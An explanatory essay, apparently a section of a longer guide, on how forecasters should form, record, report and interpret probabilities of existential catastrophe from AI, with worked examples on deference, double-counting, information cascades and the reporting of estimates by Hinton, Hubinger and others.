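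## Which number to use in private decisions

A forecaster choosing a career or deciding how much to spend on a precaution should use her all-things-considered probability, because she will decide better if she uses everything she knows, including what other people believe. In Lewis's everyday example, someone who thinks the bins go out on Thursday leaves for work on Tuesday and sees that all the neighbors have put theirs out. She has no idea what they know that she doesn't, but she may well have enough evidence to put hers out too.

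Evidence about her own reliability should also affect what she does. *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (Christensen, 2026) describes a teacher who learns that American men tend to grade papers differently when the name at the top sounds white and male. He has never noticed this bias in himself, but he would be wrong to conclude that he has no reason to grade anonymously.

Christensen also takes up the objection that modest people should doubt modesty itself. He imagines a student who defers to more experienced students, and they persuade her that deferring is irrational. She goes on deferring because she expects her beliefs to be less accurate if she ignores her own fallibility. Christensen doesn't think this appeal to accuracy works as a general defense, but he argues that a person in her position can still be rational. Accuracy is a good enough reason to defer when someone has a decision to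 make.

Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner on the difference between developing a theory and acting on it. Sumner thinks economists like him should reach their own conclusions about economic models, independently of the consensus, because that is how the profession learns. But he thinks any of them who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy. He says that, viewed from a distance, there is no objective reason to favor his view over Paul Krugman's, an economist who disagrees with him.

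### When the gap changes the decision

Suppose a precaution costs 5, a catastrophe would cost 100, and the precaution removes a fifth of the risk. If p is the probability of catastrophe without it, the precaution prevents an average loss of

p × 1/5 × 100 = 20p

The precaution is worth buying if 20p is more than 5, that is, if p is above 25%. Someone would therefore buy it if they acted on the 42% from Robins's model, but not if they acted on his all-things-considered estimate of 17%.

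If the catastrophe would cost 10,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.25%. Both of Robins's numbers are far above that, so he should buy the precaution whichever one he uses. Which number he uses matters again if the precaution costs 500.

| Cost of precaution | Loss in a catastrophe | Break-even probability | Value of precaution at 42% | Value of precaution at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 25% | 8.4 | 3.4 |
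| 5 | 10,000 | 0.25% | 840 | 340 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 25% | 840 | 340 |

A forecaster can therefore save effort by working out the break-even probability first. If both her numbers are on the same side of it, she doesn't need to settle how far to defer. People who consider an existential catastrophe enormously bad will often find that cheap precautions are worth buying at either number, and that the gap between the numbers matters only when they decide how much to spend in total.

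The "fifth" in this example should be estimated as carefully as the probability. People usually design a precaution against a particular route to disaster, so it may do nothing if their model is wrong. This hardly affects Robins, because almost 17 of his 17.4 percentage points come from the possibility that his model is right, but it matters a great deal to a forecaster who raises her model's estimate of 0.01% to 0.21% in case the model has missed something. A precaution that removes a fifth of the risk in her model removes less than a hundredth of her total risk. She should look for precautions that would also help in disasters she hasn't foreseen.

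Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, distinguishes his inside view from his all-things-considered view. His inside view since 2010 has been that everyone will probably die or be severely disempowered if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under anything close to current conditions. His all-things-considered view, which draws on reference classes and partly defers to other people who have thought about the subject, is more agnostic and has not consistently been above "probably". He thinks he differs from Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technologies in poorly understood circumstances.

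Muehlhauser wants people with the bleakest views to argue for them loudly, because he sees a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he expects public argument to have limited effect while the evidence is this unclear. He credits most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes, on things like export controls, company safety policies and technical research. If the stakes are high enough, a funder who puts the risk at 20% could support that work as readily as one who puts it at 60%.

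One critic replied tentatively that the behind-the-scenes work had probably done more harm than good, partly because export controls were feeding an arms race between the United States and China. A better estimate of the probability wouldn't settle this dispute, which is about how much of the risk the work removes. Another participant, whose estimates seemed close to the median, differed from the others in what he valued and would accept a noticeable increase in the risk if it brought faster progress in AI.

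### What the model is still for

Forecasters who keep only their all-things-considered probabilities can lose track of what they disagree about. Suppose two people both give an 80% chance that someone builds dangerous AI systems. One gives a 75% chance that people would then fail to contain them, and the other gives 5%, so their models put the overall risk at 60% and 4%. If they treat each other as equally reliable and average the two, both will say 32% and appear to agree. Their models show that they disagree only about containment, so that is the question to investigate.

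The models also help when new evidence arrives. If a study of containment persuades the first person to lower her 75% to 50%, her model's output falls from 60% to 40%, and her average with the other person falls from 32% to 22%. Someone who remembered only the 32% would have to guess how much to change it. The average would change again if the other person read the study and revised the 5%.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, nearly gave up on the field because he thought he first needed an inside view, which meant working out for himself, before graduating, whether AI was dangerous and which research would help most. He now thinks that finding the truth is a fairly weak reason to form an inside view, since it isn't hard to find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and average their opinions. Motivation and research quality are reasons that matter more to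 him. He finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, and a researcher makes many small choices every day that depend on understanding why the work matters.

He illustrates the second reason with ten good researchers who all believe different things. His all-things-considered view should give each of them a 10% chance of being right. But he would get much more done by picking one at random and fully adopting that person's approach than by trying to work from all ten at once, even if only one of them is right. He can work as if the approach is correct while still believing it probably isn't.

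Nanda made his own career choice similarly. He spent a year on three internships, then took a job at Anthropic studying what happens inside AI models. He wasn't sure it was his best option, but he knew he could leave. He says he tries hard to form his own views and then defers a lot when making big decisions. He asks other researchers how their work reduces existential risk, repeats the answer in his own words so they can correct it, and looks for claims that, if false, would change what they work on.

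### Dividing research effort

If every researcher deferred to the same experts and then worked on whatever looked most promising, nobody would explore the alternatives. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, recalls that in the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher argues that geology was better off with that minority, even if the evidence at the time favored the other side.

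He makes the argument precise with a group of N chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use either of two methods, and at most one of the two will work. If n chemists use a method, it succeeds with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra chemists help. If the better method has p₁ and the other has p₂, the best number to put on the better one is

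n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the methods have chances of 60% and 30%. If everyone uses the better method, the group has a 60% chance of success. If 57 use it and 43 use the other, the chance rises to 83%. The better method has so many users that the first chemist to switch lowers its chance by only 0.02 percentage points and adds about 1.5 points through the other method. With fewer than 14 chemists, all of them should use the better method, so a small field has less reason to divide its efforts than a large one.

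This argument doesn't justify overconfidence. *Let's not agree to disagree* (2019) challenges the idea that scientists divide their work well by refusing to change their minds. All 100 of Kitcher's chemists can agree that the second method is half as promising, and 43 of them can still have good reason to work on it. If they cared only about winning a prize for the discovery, some would still choose the second method because they would share the credit with fewer people. They would settle at 72 on the first method and 28 on the second, for an 81% chance of success, without anyone holding a false belief.

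Diversity of opinion helps a group only for a time. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many of the things that help groups solve problems work by keeping a variety of solutions in play while the group moves toward agreement. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that the same mechanisms can delay agreement on a theory that works. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who found that a group can preserve diversity either by limiting the information its members receive or by having them start with extreme opinions. If it does both, the diversity lasts too long and the group does worse than it would with either alone. Researchers who start out almost certain about AI risk and read mainly their allies may have this problem.

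Kitcher also assumes that the chemists know each method's chances, which researchers working on existential risk do not. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes a model in which scientists learn how good an approach is only by exploring it. Researchers who don't know the exact chances still have reason to try several approaches, but they can't work out the best split between them.

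Lewis suspects that groundbreaking researchers may generally have to be overconfident, because few people could bear to spend their lives on an idea they expect to fail. He considers this overconfidence a drawback that the community should limit rather than celebrate. A researcher who can't do the work without believing in it can at least use her all-things-considered estimate when she advises a government or decides how much of her savings to spend.

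### Keeping a record of both numbers

Two probabilities and the reasons they differ are hard to remember, so a forecaster should write them down with the date. The imaginary forecaster might record that on October 7, 2026, she put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 40% on her independent impression and 19% all things considered. She might explain the gap by noting that the people she trusts most are at about 8% and that she gave their log-odds the same weight as her own.

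Suppose that a year later those people have moved to 16% and she has learned nothing new. Her all-things-considered probability should rise to 26%. If they had stayed at 8%, her own impression would have had to rise from 40% to 59% to produce the same change. Without the record, she could easily mistake their change of mind for a discovery of her own. The reasons are useful too, because if the others rose in deference to her, she would be counting her own opinion twice by following them.

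Several estimates made on different days are better than one, because mood affects the answer. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for doom sounds suspiciously specific. The researcher Katja Grace suggested to him that people may keep only some of the evidence in mind at once, so different considerations stand out at different times. A forecaster who answers on ten days over a month can see how much her estimate changes when the evidence hasn't.

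### Expecting to be more worried later

A record can also reveal changes that the forecaster should have seen coming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, asks how worried people will feel when they can see advanced AI up close, and argues that they should worry accordingly now. His example concerns GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her probability today should be

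0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

People can misjudge how they will react to a future model because a distant machine doesn't feel frightening. If a forecaster imagines that seeing a frighteningly smart GPT-6 would put her estimate of the risk at only 20%, she will say 18% today. When the model arrives as she expected, she will jump to 50% without having learned much. In the earlier example, where the break-even probability was 25%, she would have turned down a precaution she should have bought.

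Carlsmith found this mistake in his own 5% estimate from 2021. He had given a 65% chance that the systems he worried about would exist by 2070, so his estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. On reflection, he expected that facing such systems would scare him much more than an 8% risk would.

The rule limits only the average change, so a forecaster can still think her number will probably move in a particular direction. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace about a boat on a river. You are 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't, a sign after one mile will tell you. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is 8% now, and you should expect it to rise to 10% when you pass the first mile without seeing a sign. The 20% chance that a sign brings it down to zero balances the likely rise. Someone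 who thinks that powerful AI is likely but probably safe may similarly expect to become a little more worried before becoming less worried.

A forecaster should also never give more than a 1/x chance that her probability will rise to x times its present value. If she is at 1%, for example, she can give at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should give at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

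The same check applies to deference. Carlsmith imagines a skeptic who keeps her probability of doom below 0.1% because no leading journal has published the case for it. If she gives such a paper a 10% chance of appearing, and would go above 1% if it did, her probability should already be above 0.1%. A forecaster who expects the people she trusts to become more worried on average should raise her all-things-considered probability now.

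Predicting how afraid someone will be later is useful only if their judgment will be better by then. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane, and she should ignore that. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then. If his future self were less afraid, he would listen to that too and not dismiss it as a bias.

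A forecaster shouldn't keep an old estimate just to be consistent. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% soon after publishing it, a change he should have considered less than 50% likely. New evidence may have justified the change, or he may have been wrong, in which case he thinks it is best to "just say oops". A forecaster who wrote down 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should act on the 10% and use the old estimate to look for what she missed.

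## Which number to give in public, and how to read one

A forecaster should use her all-things-considered probability when making her own decisions. When she gives a number in public, other people will combine it with numbers they have heard elsewhere, and if hers already takes some of those into account, they can easily count them twice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose again that two forecasters, Ines and Omar, start with a 1% prior and find separate evidence, each piece of which alone would justify 10%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 11, so together they justify 55%.

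If Ines and Omar both publish their independent impressions, a listener hears 10% and 10% and can work out the 55% for herself. But suppose Omar hears Ines first, combines her evidence with his own correctly, and reports 55%. A listener who takes 10% and 55% for independent judgments will multiply the prior odds by 11 for Ines and by 121 for Omar:

1/99 × 11 × 121 = 13.4

Those odds are a probability of 93%. Nobody has lied or misjudged any evidence, but the listener has counted what Ines found twice.

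The error grows quickly if people repeat it. Suppose the listener has her own evidence, also worth 10%, adds it to her 93%, and publishes the result.

| Reports a newcomer hears | Correct conclusion | Conclusion if the newcomer treats them as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 55% | 55% |
| 10% and 55% | 55% | 93% |
| 10%, 55% and 99.3% | 93% | 99.9995% |

The problem remains if people report averages. If Ines's estimate is 60% and Omar's own impression is 10%, he might report the average, 35%. A listener who then averages 60% and 35% gets 47.5%, which gives Ines's estimate three quarters of the weight when the listener meant to give it half.

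If the listener knew that Omar's 55% already included what Ines found, she could safely adopt it. That is easy to find out with two people, but in a field where hundreds of people have heard one another's estimates, nobody can trace who influenced whom. Independent impressions reduce this problem but don't remove it, because people who have read the same arguments still share evidence.

### Information cascades

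Deference can also stop new evidence from reaching the public. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which people see what others chose but not why, and sensibly ignore their own evidence and copy the choice.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. They chose one of two urns at random and didn't tell the participants which. Urn A held two light balls and one dark ball, and urn B held two dark and one light. Each participant in turn drew a ball, looked at it privately, put it back, and announced a guess about which urn it was. A correct guess earned money.

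Suppose the first two people both draw light balls and say "A". The third draws a dark one. Her ball halves the odds of A, but each of the two earlier guesses doubled them, so the odds are still 2 to 1 for A and she should say "A" too. She would have said the same after drawing a light ball, so the fourth person learns nothing from her guess. The fourth person is then in the same position she was, as is everyone after that, so a hundred people may agree based on only two balls.

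Anderson and Holt saw cascades form in roughly seven in ten of the rounds where earlier guesses made one possible. In some of those cascades, later participants followed the earlier guesses to the wrong urn even though their own balls pointed to the right one. In theory, a long line of people who reason correctly, and who trust their own ball when the evidence is evenly balanced, settles on the wrong urn one time in five. If 100 people announced the colors they drew instead of their guesses, the majority color would point to the wrong urn less than one time in a thousand.

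Cascades are also fragile. If someone in the middle of the line shows everyone a dark ball, the odds for A fall to 2 to 1, and the next person's draw matters again. Publishing an independent impression is like showing the ball.

A probability can carry more information than a choice between two urns, because a forecaster who mostly defers can still adjust her number slightly. But listeners can interpret a small adjustment only if they know what she was deferring to, and rounding to "about 10%" hides the adjustment.

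Aird tries to feel comfortable reporting his own impression even when people with more expertise disagree, and to make clear whether he is reporting that impression or his all-things-considered belief. He recommends these habits in *Independent impressions*, partly to avoid cascades, which might leave a community with beliefs that are too certain and too alike. One reader suggested that people who contribute mainly by sharing opinions could go further, concentrating on how things work and partly ignoring what others believe. Their beliefs would then be less useful to themselves but more valuable to everybody else.

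Aird thought that whether to report an independent impression depended on the context, but that it was always important to say which kind of estimate was being given.

### When the audience wants advice

Most people who hear a public figure's estimate won't combine it with other experts' estimates or a prior of their own, and they don't intend to study the subject. They want to know how worried to be, and they treat the number as advice.

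For them, an independent impression can be bad advice. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 60% chance of needing surgery, and three equally good colleagues who have seen the same scans say 10%, the patient would want to know about their estimates before deciding. If the doctor reports only the 60%, she withholds relevant information, even if she describes her own opinion accurately. Similarly, a comment under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* calls it fairly reasonable for people who won't evaluate the arguments about existential risk themselves to defer to a vague consensus of people they trust.

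The better number to give depends on how the listener will use it. Someone pooling the opinions of twenty experts needs each expert's independent impression, while someone who will hear one interview and then write to a legislator needs the all-things-considered figure. A speaker on television is usually addressing both kinds of listener, and can serve both by giving both numbers and labeling each.

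### What happened to Hinton's two figures

In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He said he doesn't give that number because other people think the risk is lower, and that a plausible figure that takes into account "the opinions of everybody I know" is 10 to 20%. He added that humanity has a good chance of surviving but had better think very hard about how.

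Hinton's statement gives listeners most of what they need, because it includes both his own view, 50%, and the 15% he reached after taking other people's views into account. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the people he knows average 5%. If he combined the views with a linear pool (a weighted average), he must have given his own 22% of the weight. A listener who then averaged his 15% equally with the same people's 5% would get 10%, and Hinton's own view would count for only 11% of the result, when she meant it to count for half. She should either use the 50% in her average or accept the 15% without averaging again.

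Few people who repeat Hinton's estimate give both of his figures. The campaign site If Anyone Builds It gives only the higher one, more than 50%, as does *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, a list of references for a video. The campaign site accurately describes the figure as one of his "personal estimates". But readers don't learn that Hinton had a lower figure for people who want to know what to believe, and they may compare his higher figure with estimates on the same page from people who had already allowed for disagreement.

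News reports tend to give the lower range without the higher figure, and they differ on which event it refers to. *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (Currier, 2024) quotes a Guardian report that gives the range as the chance of extinction within three decades. TechSpot quotes Hinton giving the same range as the chance of AI systems taking over, and calling it "just a wild guess".

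In September 2026, a BBC presenter asked Hinton whether he shared another person's view that AI had more than a one in ten chance of wiping out humanity, perhaps within ten years. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that nobody really knows how to estimate it.

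| Hinton's figure | Event | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Existential threat | None given | If Anyone Builds It |
| 10 to 20% | Human extinction | Three decades | Currier |
| 10 to 20% | AI takes over | None given | TechSpot |
| 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | A decade | NDTV |

The last row is weaker than the others, because someone whose own estimate is 5% and someone whose own estimate is 30% could both call 10% reasonable. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* soon turned it into a stronger claim, reporting that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". Anyone who lists that as a new estimate, alongside the one Hinton was asked about, is counting one number twice.

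### Answers that serve another purpose

Forecasts have many uses besides informing people, including small talk, attention and reputation, as the economist Tim Harford pointed out in the Financial Times on September 23, 2026. Harford tells the story of an astrologer at the court of Louis XI who correctly predicted a lady's death. The king suspected either murder or real foresight and decided to have him executed, but first asked the astrologer when he himself would die. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, which gave the king a reason to keep him alive.

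Few forecasters have that much at stake, but many care what listeners think of them. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen worked out how two common incentives would change what economic forecasters report.

In one of their models, forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever is most accurate. They exaggerate whatever sets them apart, because a winner who agrees with the crowd has to share the prize. Suppose ten people must say whether an event will happen, and all of them think it has a 20% chance. If everyone says no, each has an 80% chance of winning a tenth of the prize, so their expected share is 8%. If one person says yes while the others say no, that person has a 20% chance of winning the whole prize.

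In the other model, forecasters want a reputation for being well informed. If the audience takes their reports at face value, forecasters have an incentive to shade them toward what everyone already expected, because an unusual forecast is more likely to turn out wrong and make them look ignorant. An audience that knows about this incentive will correct for it. Forecasters then stop shading, but they can credibly convey only something rough, such as "high" or "low".

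Neither model fits extinction exactly, because in both the audience learns what happened. No one will ever see an estimate of extinction risk proved wrong, so the forecaster's reputation depends only on her listeners' existing opinions. She gains by giving a high estimate to a group that sees alarm as a sign of seriousness and a low one to a group that sees it as a sign of gullibility, and she may well do both.

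People have accused AI researchers of both overstating and understating their risk estimates in public. Isaac King complained in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that many people had started giving a high number to show which group they belong to or to start a conversation, like the LessWrong respondent with the "signaling answer". Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, has claimed that senior people at AI companies choose their words to sound sensible in public but admit to fear in private. Without a record of what the same people say in both settings, a listener can't tell which way to correct their figures.

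### September 2026

Coxon made that claim on September 8, 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

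Hubinger, a former colleague, replied that Coxon was correct. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger as writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he said the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

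Axios reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views. Many people read Hubinger's reply as either a public-relations disaster or a calculated attempt to make Anthropic's products sound powerful just before it sold shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, was shocked by the warnings but thought some of the messaging could be marketing, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

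Coxon gave the end of the decade as his date but no probability, while Hubinger gave a 10% probability for the period to 2036. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and attaches it to Coxon's date, although the summary below it keeps the two claims separate. If the 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk by 2030 would be only about 4%.

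Hubinger's sentence is clearer than most public estimates, because it names an event and a period. It still leaves several things open:

- He didn't say whether he had adjusted for people who disagree. The word "personally" tells readers that he isn't speaking for Anthropic, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out, but an all-things-considered probability is personal too.
- "Over 10%" is a floor. It is true of someone at 11% and of someone at 80%, and the coverage mostly treated it as if it meant 10%.
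- He didn't separate the chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade from the chance that it then kills everyone. If he gives its arrival 50%, and thinks extinction would need it, his figure implies a risk above 20% once it arrives. If he gives its arrival 90%, the figure implies only a little over 11%.
- He didn't say what he expected governments and companies to do about it.

Other warnings that week were less definite. Samuel Marks, who also leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years. That covers more than extinction, and he gave no probability. Christiano had published a careful list of percentages in 2023, but this time he described the risk in words. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a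 "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Readers can't tell whether that is higher or lower than his earlier estimate of 22% for AI takeover, which had no fixed deadline.

These four statements were connected, though a reader who saw them all might have felt that one expert after another was confirming the danger. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had worked at the same company and knew the same arguments, Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon, and the BBC asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure. Their agreement is good evidence that concern is real and widespread among people who build AI, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk than four separate investigations would be.

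People inside and outside the companies may also have understood the 10% differently. Axios suggested that inside an AI lab it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people elsewhere compare it to a one in ten chance that a plane will crash. Anyone using the number to make a decision should read it as the outsiders do. A forecaster who says 10% because she is very uncertain still expects the catastrophe in one case out of ten, and if she doesn't expect that, she should give a different number.

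### The argument against using the figures in policy

The publicity prompted the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor to reissue their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) in October 2026. They argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on anyone's probability of extinction from AI, though they accept that private decision makers may find such forecasts helpful. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't one unless the forecaster can explain it.

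They see three ways a forecaster can explain her estimate. She can count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory about AI. Or she can offer her own judgment, but then people have to trust her, and judgments vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters.

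Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't supply the missing trust, because it shows little about whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, one of whom always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she calls a one-in-a-million risk 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with squared error.

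Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck affects each of them separately. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either score. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. An organizer could plausibly collect that many, which would make it easier to identify people who exaggerate small risks but wouldn't establish that anyone is good at forecasting extinction.

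Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters with a range of estimates have an incentive to report the high end, because the logarithmic penalty for a forecast of zero is unlimited if the event happens. This last argument is weaker than it looks because, as they concede in a note, forecasters get the best expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting the mean of their range, which is also the number they should bet on.

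Their argument about anchoring is stronger. Now that the tournament's medians are public, forecasters who earn points for predicting one another can start from those medians and adjust a little. Estimates may then converge without anyone learning anything, as in an information cascade.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers help officials understand experts, because they think experts are putting numbers on vague fears and officials are left with only a vague fear again. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as an optimist about AI because her probability of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling it optimism.

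In the new preface, Narayanan, who advises the LEAP expert panel, and Kapoor say that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and that quantitative forecasts are generally good. They don't expect worried people to stop quoting probabilities, but they want policymakers to recognize that no validated method produced those numbers.

### What forecasters reply

Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered the original essay in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She noted that the essay calls the risk "negligible" for some purposes and says that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. These claims are forecasts too, and she asked how much the risk would increase. Leaving out the number makes a forecast harder to check and does not make it better founded.

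Her best evidence that numbers communicate more than words comes from the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On December 15, 2021, Foreign Policy said that Moscow probably wouldn't move, while the Metaculus community gave an invasion a 34% chance. On January 28, President Biden called it a distinct possibility, and Metaculus was at 45%. On February 9, an Al Jazeera article said that Russia would not invade, and two days later Metaculus jumped to 70%. Readers could see the estimate rise, which is hard to tell from "probably won't" and "distinct possibility". But those forecasters could learn from troop movements and previous wars, and the question was settled within weeks, so the example is better evidence for expressing forecasts as numbers than for trusting the numbers about extinction.

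Hickman also thinks numbers help people find out why they disagree. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. A cyberattack carried out with AI then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The skeptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

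But the skeptic's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 by itself, so her starting estimate should have been at least ten times higher. Someone who had said only that the risk was negligible, and that an attack would worry her, would never have noticed the inconsistency. The skeptic's error therefore supports Hickman's case better than the example as Hickman told it.

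Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to be worth having if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a note that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible political principle, but a government that follows it is in effect acting as though the risk were low, and it can't justify that by claiming that nobody knows how high the risk is.

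Another reader pointed out that a single probability, high or low, already includes a guess about what governments will do, so it can't show a government how much a policy would change the risk. If astronomers were sure of deflecting every dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be near zero, but canceling the deflection program for that reason would be a mistake. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same complaint in a footnote and favors giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response, because someone who says 90% may think that nobody can prevent the catastrophe, or that people could prevent it but won't. If listeners assume the first when the speaker means the second, they may give up on a danger they could have avoided.

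Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare percentage can't justify a costly law. An official who hears one should ask for the reasoning, and for how the risk would change under the proposed policies. But she can't avoid having some view of how likely the catastrophe is, and she can examine that view more easily if she writes it down as a number.

### Numbers or plain words

King shares the worry about AI but thinks quoting numbers makes it harder to explain. He argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange and many find extinction by AI strange, so presenting both at once encourages them to reject both. He would rather first get people used to saying "60% I'll go to the party tonight", and simply tell a general audience that AI is risky. To people who understand probability, he would describe a specific event instead of using the term P(doom). He says the term leaves several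 things unclear, including whether it means an inside-view or an ultimate probability.

One reader objected that if you only say "it's risky", people can reply that every technology is risky and we are still here, and the reader saw no way to answer that without probabilities. King said that the other person would then have been the one to bring up probabilities. The reader also doubted that avoiding the term "p(doom)" would make the subject less tribal, since believing that AI may kill everyone marks someone as part of a group far more clearly than the jargon does. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a different reason for stating an honest number. Most people have never heard the arguments and don't know how worried people in the field are, so they learn something from a figure and have a reason to ask why.

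An estimate is still informative even if it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the odds are off by that much in either direction, an estimate of 10% means a risk between about 1% and 53%. That range is wide but excludes one in ten thousand, which may be all a decision maker needs to know when considering a cheap precaution. Another reader was therefore too pessimistic when he dismissed the figures because he thought an error of this size made every estimate compatible with any risk from 0 to 100%.

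Harford would doubt the value of these numbers even if they were accurate. He describes a mainframe computer company that had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Its planners hadn't thought about whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles, so they wouldn't have known what to build even with a perfect forecast. He wonders whether exchanging estimates of doom is a way to start serious conversations about AI or a way to avoid them. The answer probably depends on whether people ask further questions once they have heard the estimates.

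### A checklist

A speaker can answer most of the likely questions in two sentences. The imaginary forecaster might say, "I put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 40% on my own reading of the evidence, and about 20% after allowing for people who disagree. Both figures assume that governments respond about as much as they do now." A reader can look for the same details in someone else's figure.

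1. **Event and deadline.** Is it extinction, a takeover or something wider, and by what date?
2. **Conditions.** Does the figure assume that someone builds superintelligence, or that governments respond in a particular way?
3. **Kind of number.** Is it a model's output, an independent impression or an all-things-considered probability?
4. **Overlap.** Whose opinions and evidence does it already include, and has the reader counted them elsewhere?
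5. **Precision.** Is it a best guess, a range or a floor such as "over 10%"?
6. **Reasons.** What is it based on, and what would change it?
7. **Occasion.** Did the speaker volunteer the figure or react to someone else's, and what could they gain by going high or low?
8. **Original words.** Do they match the headline?
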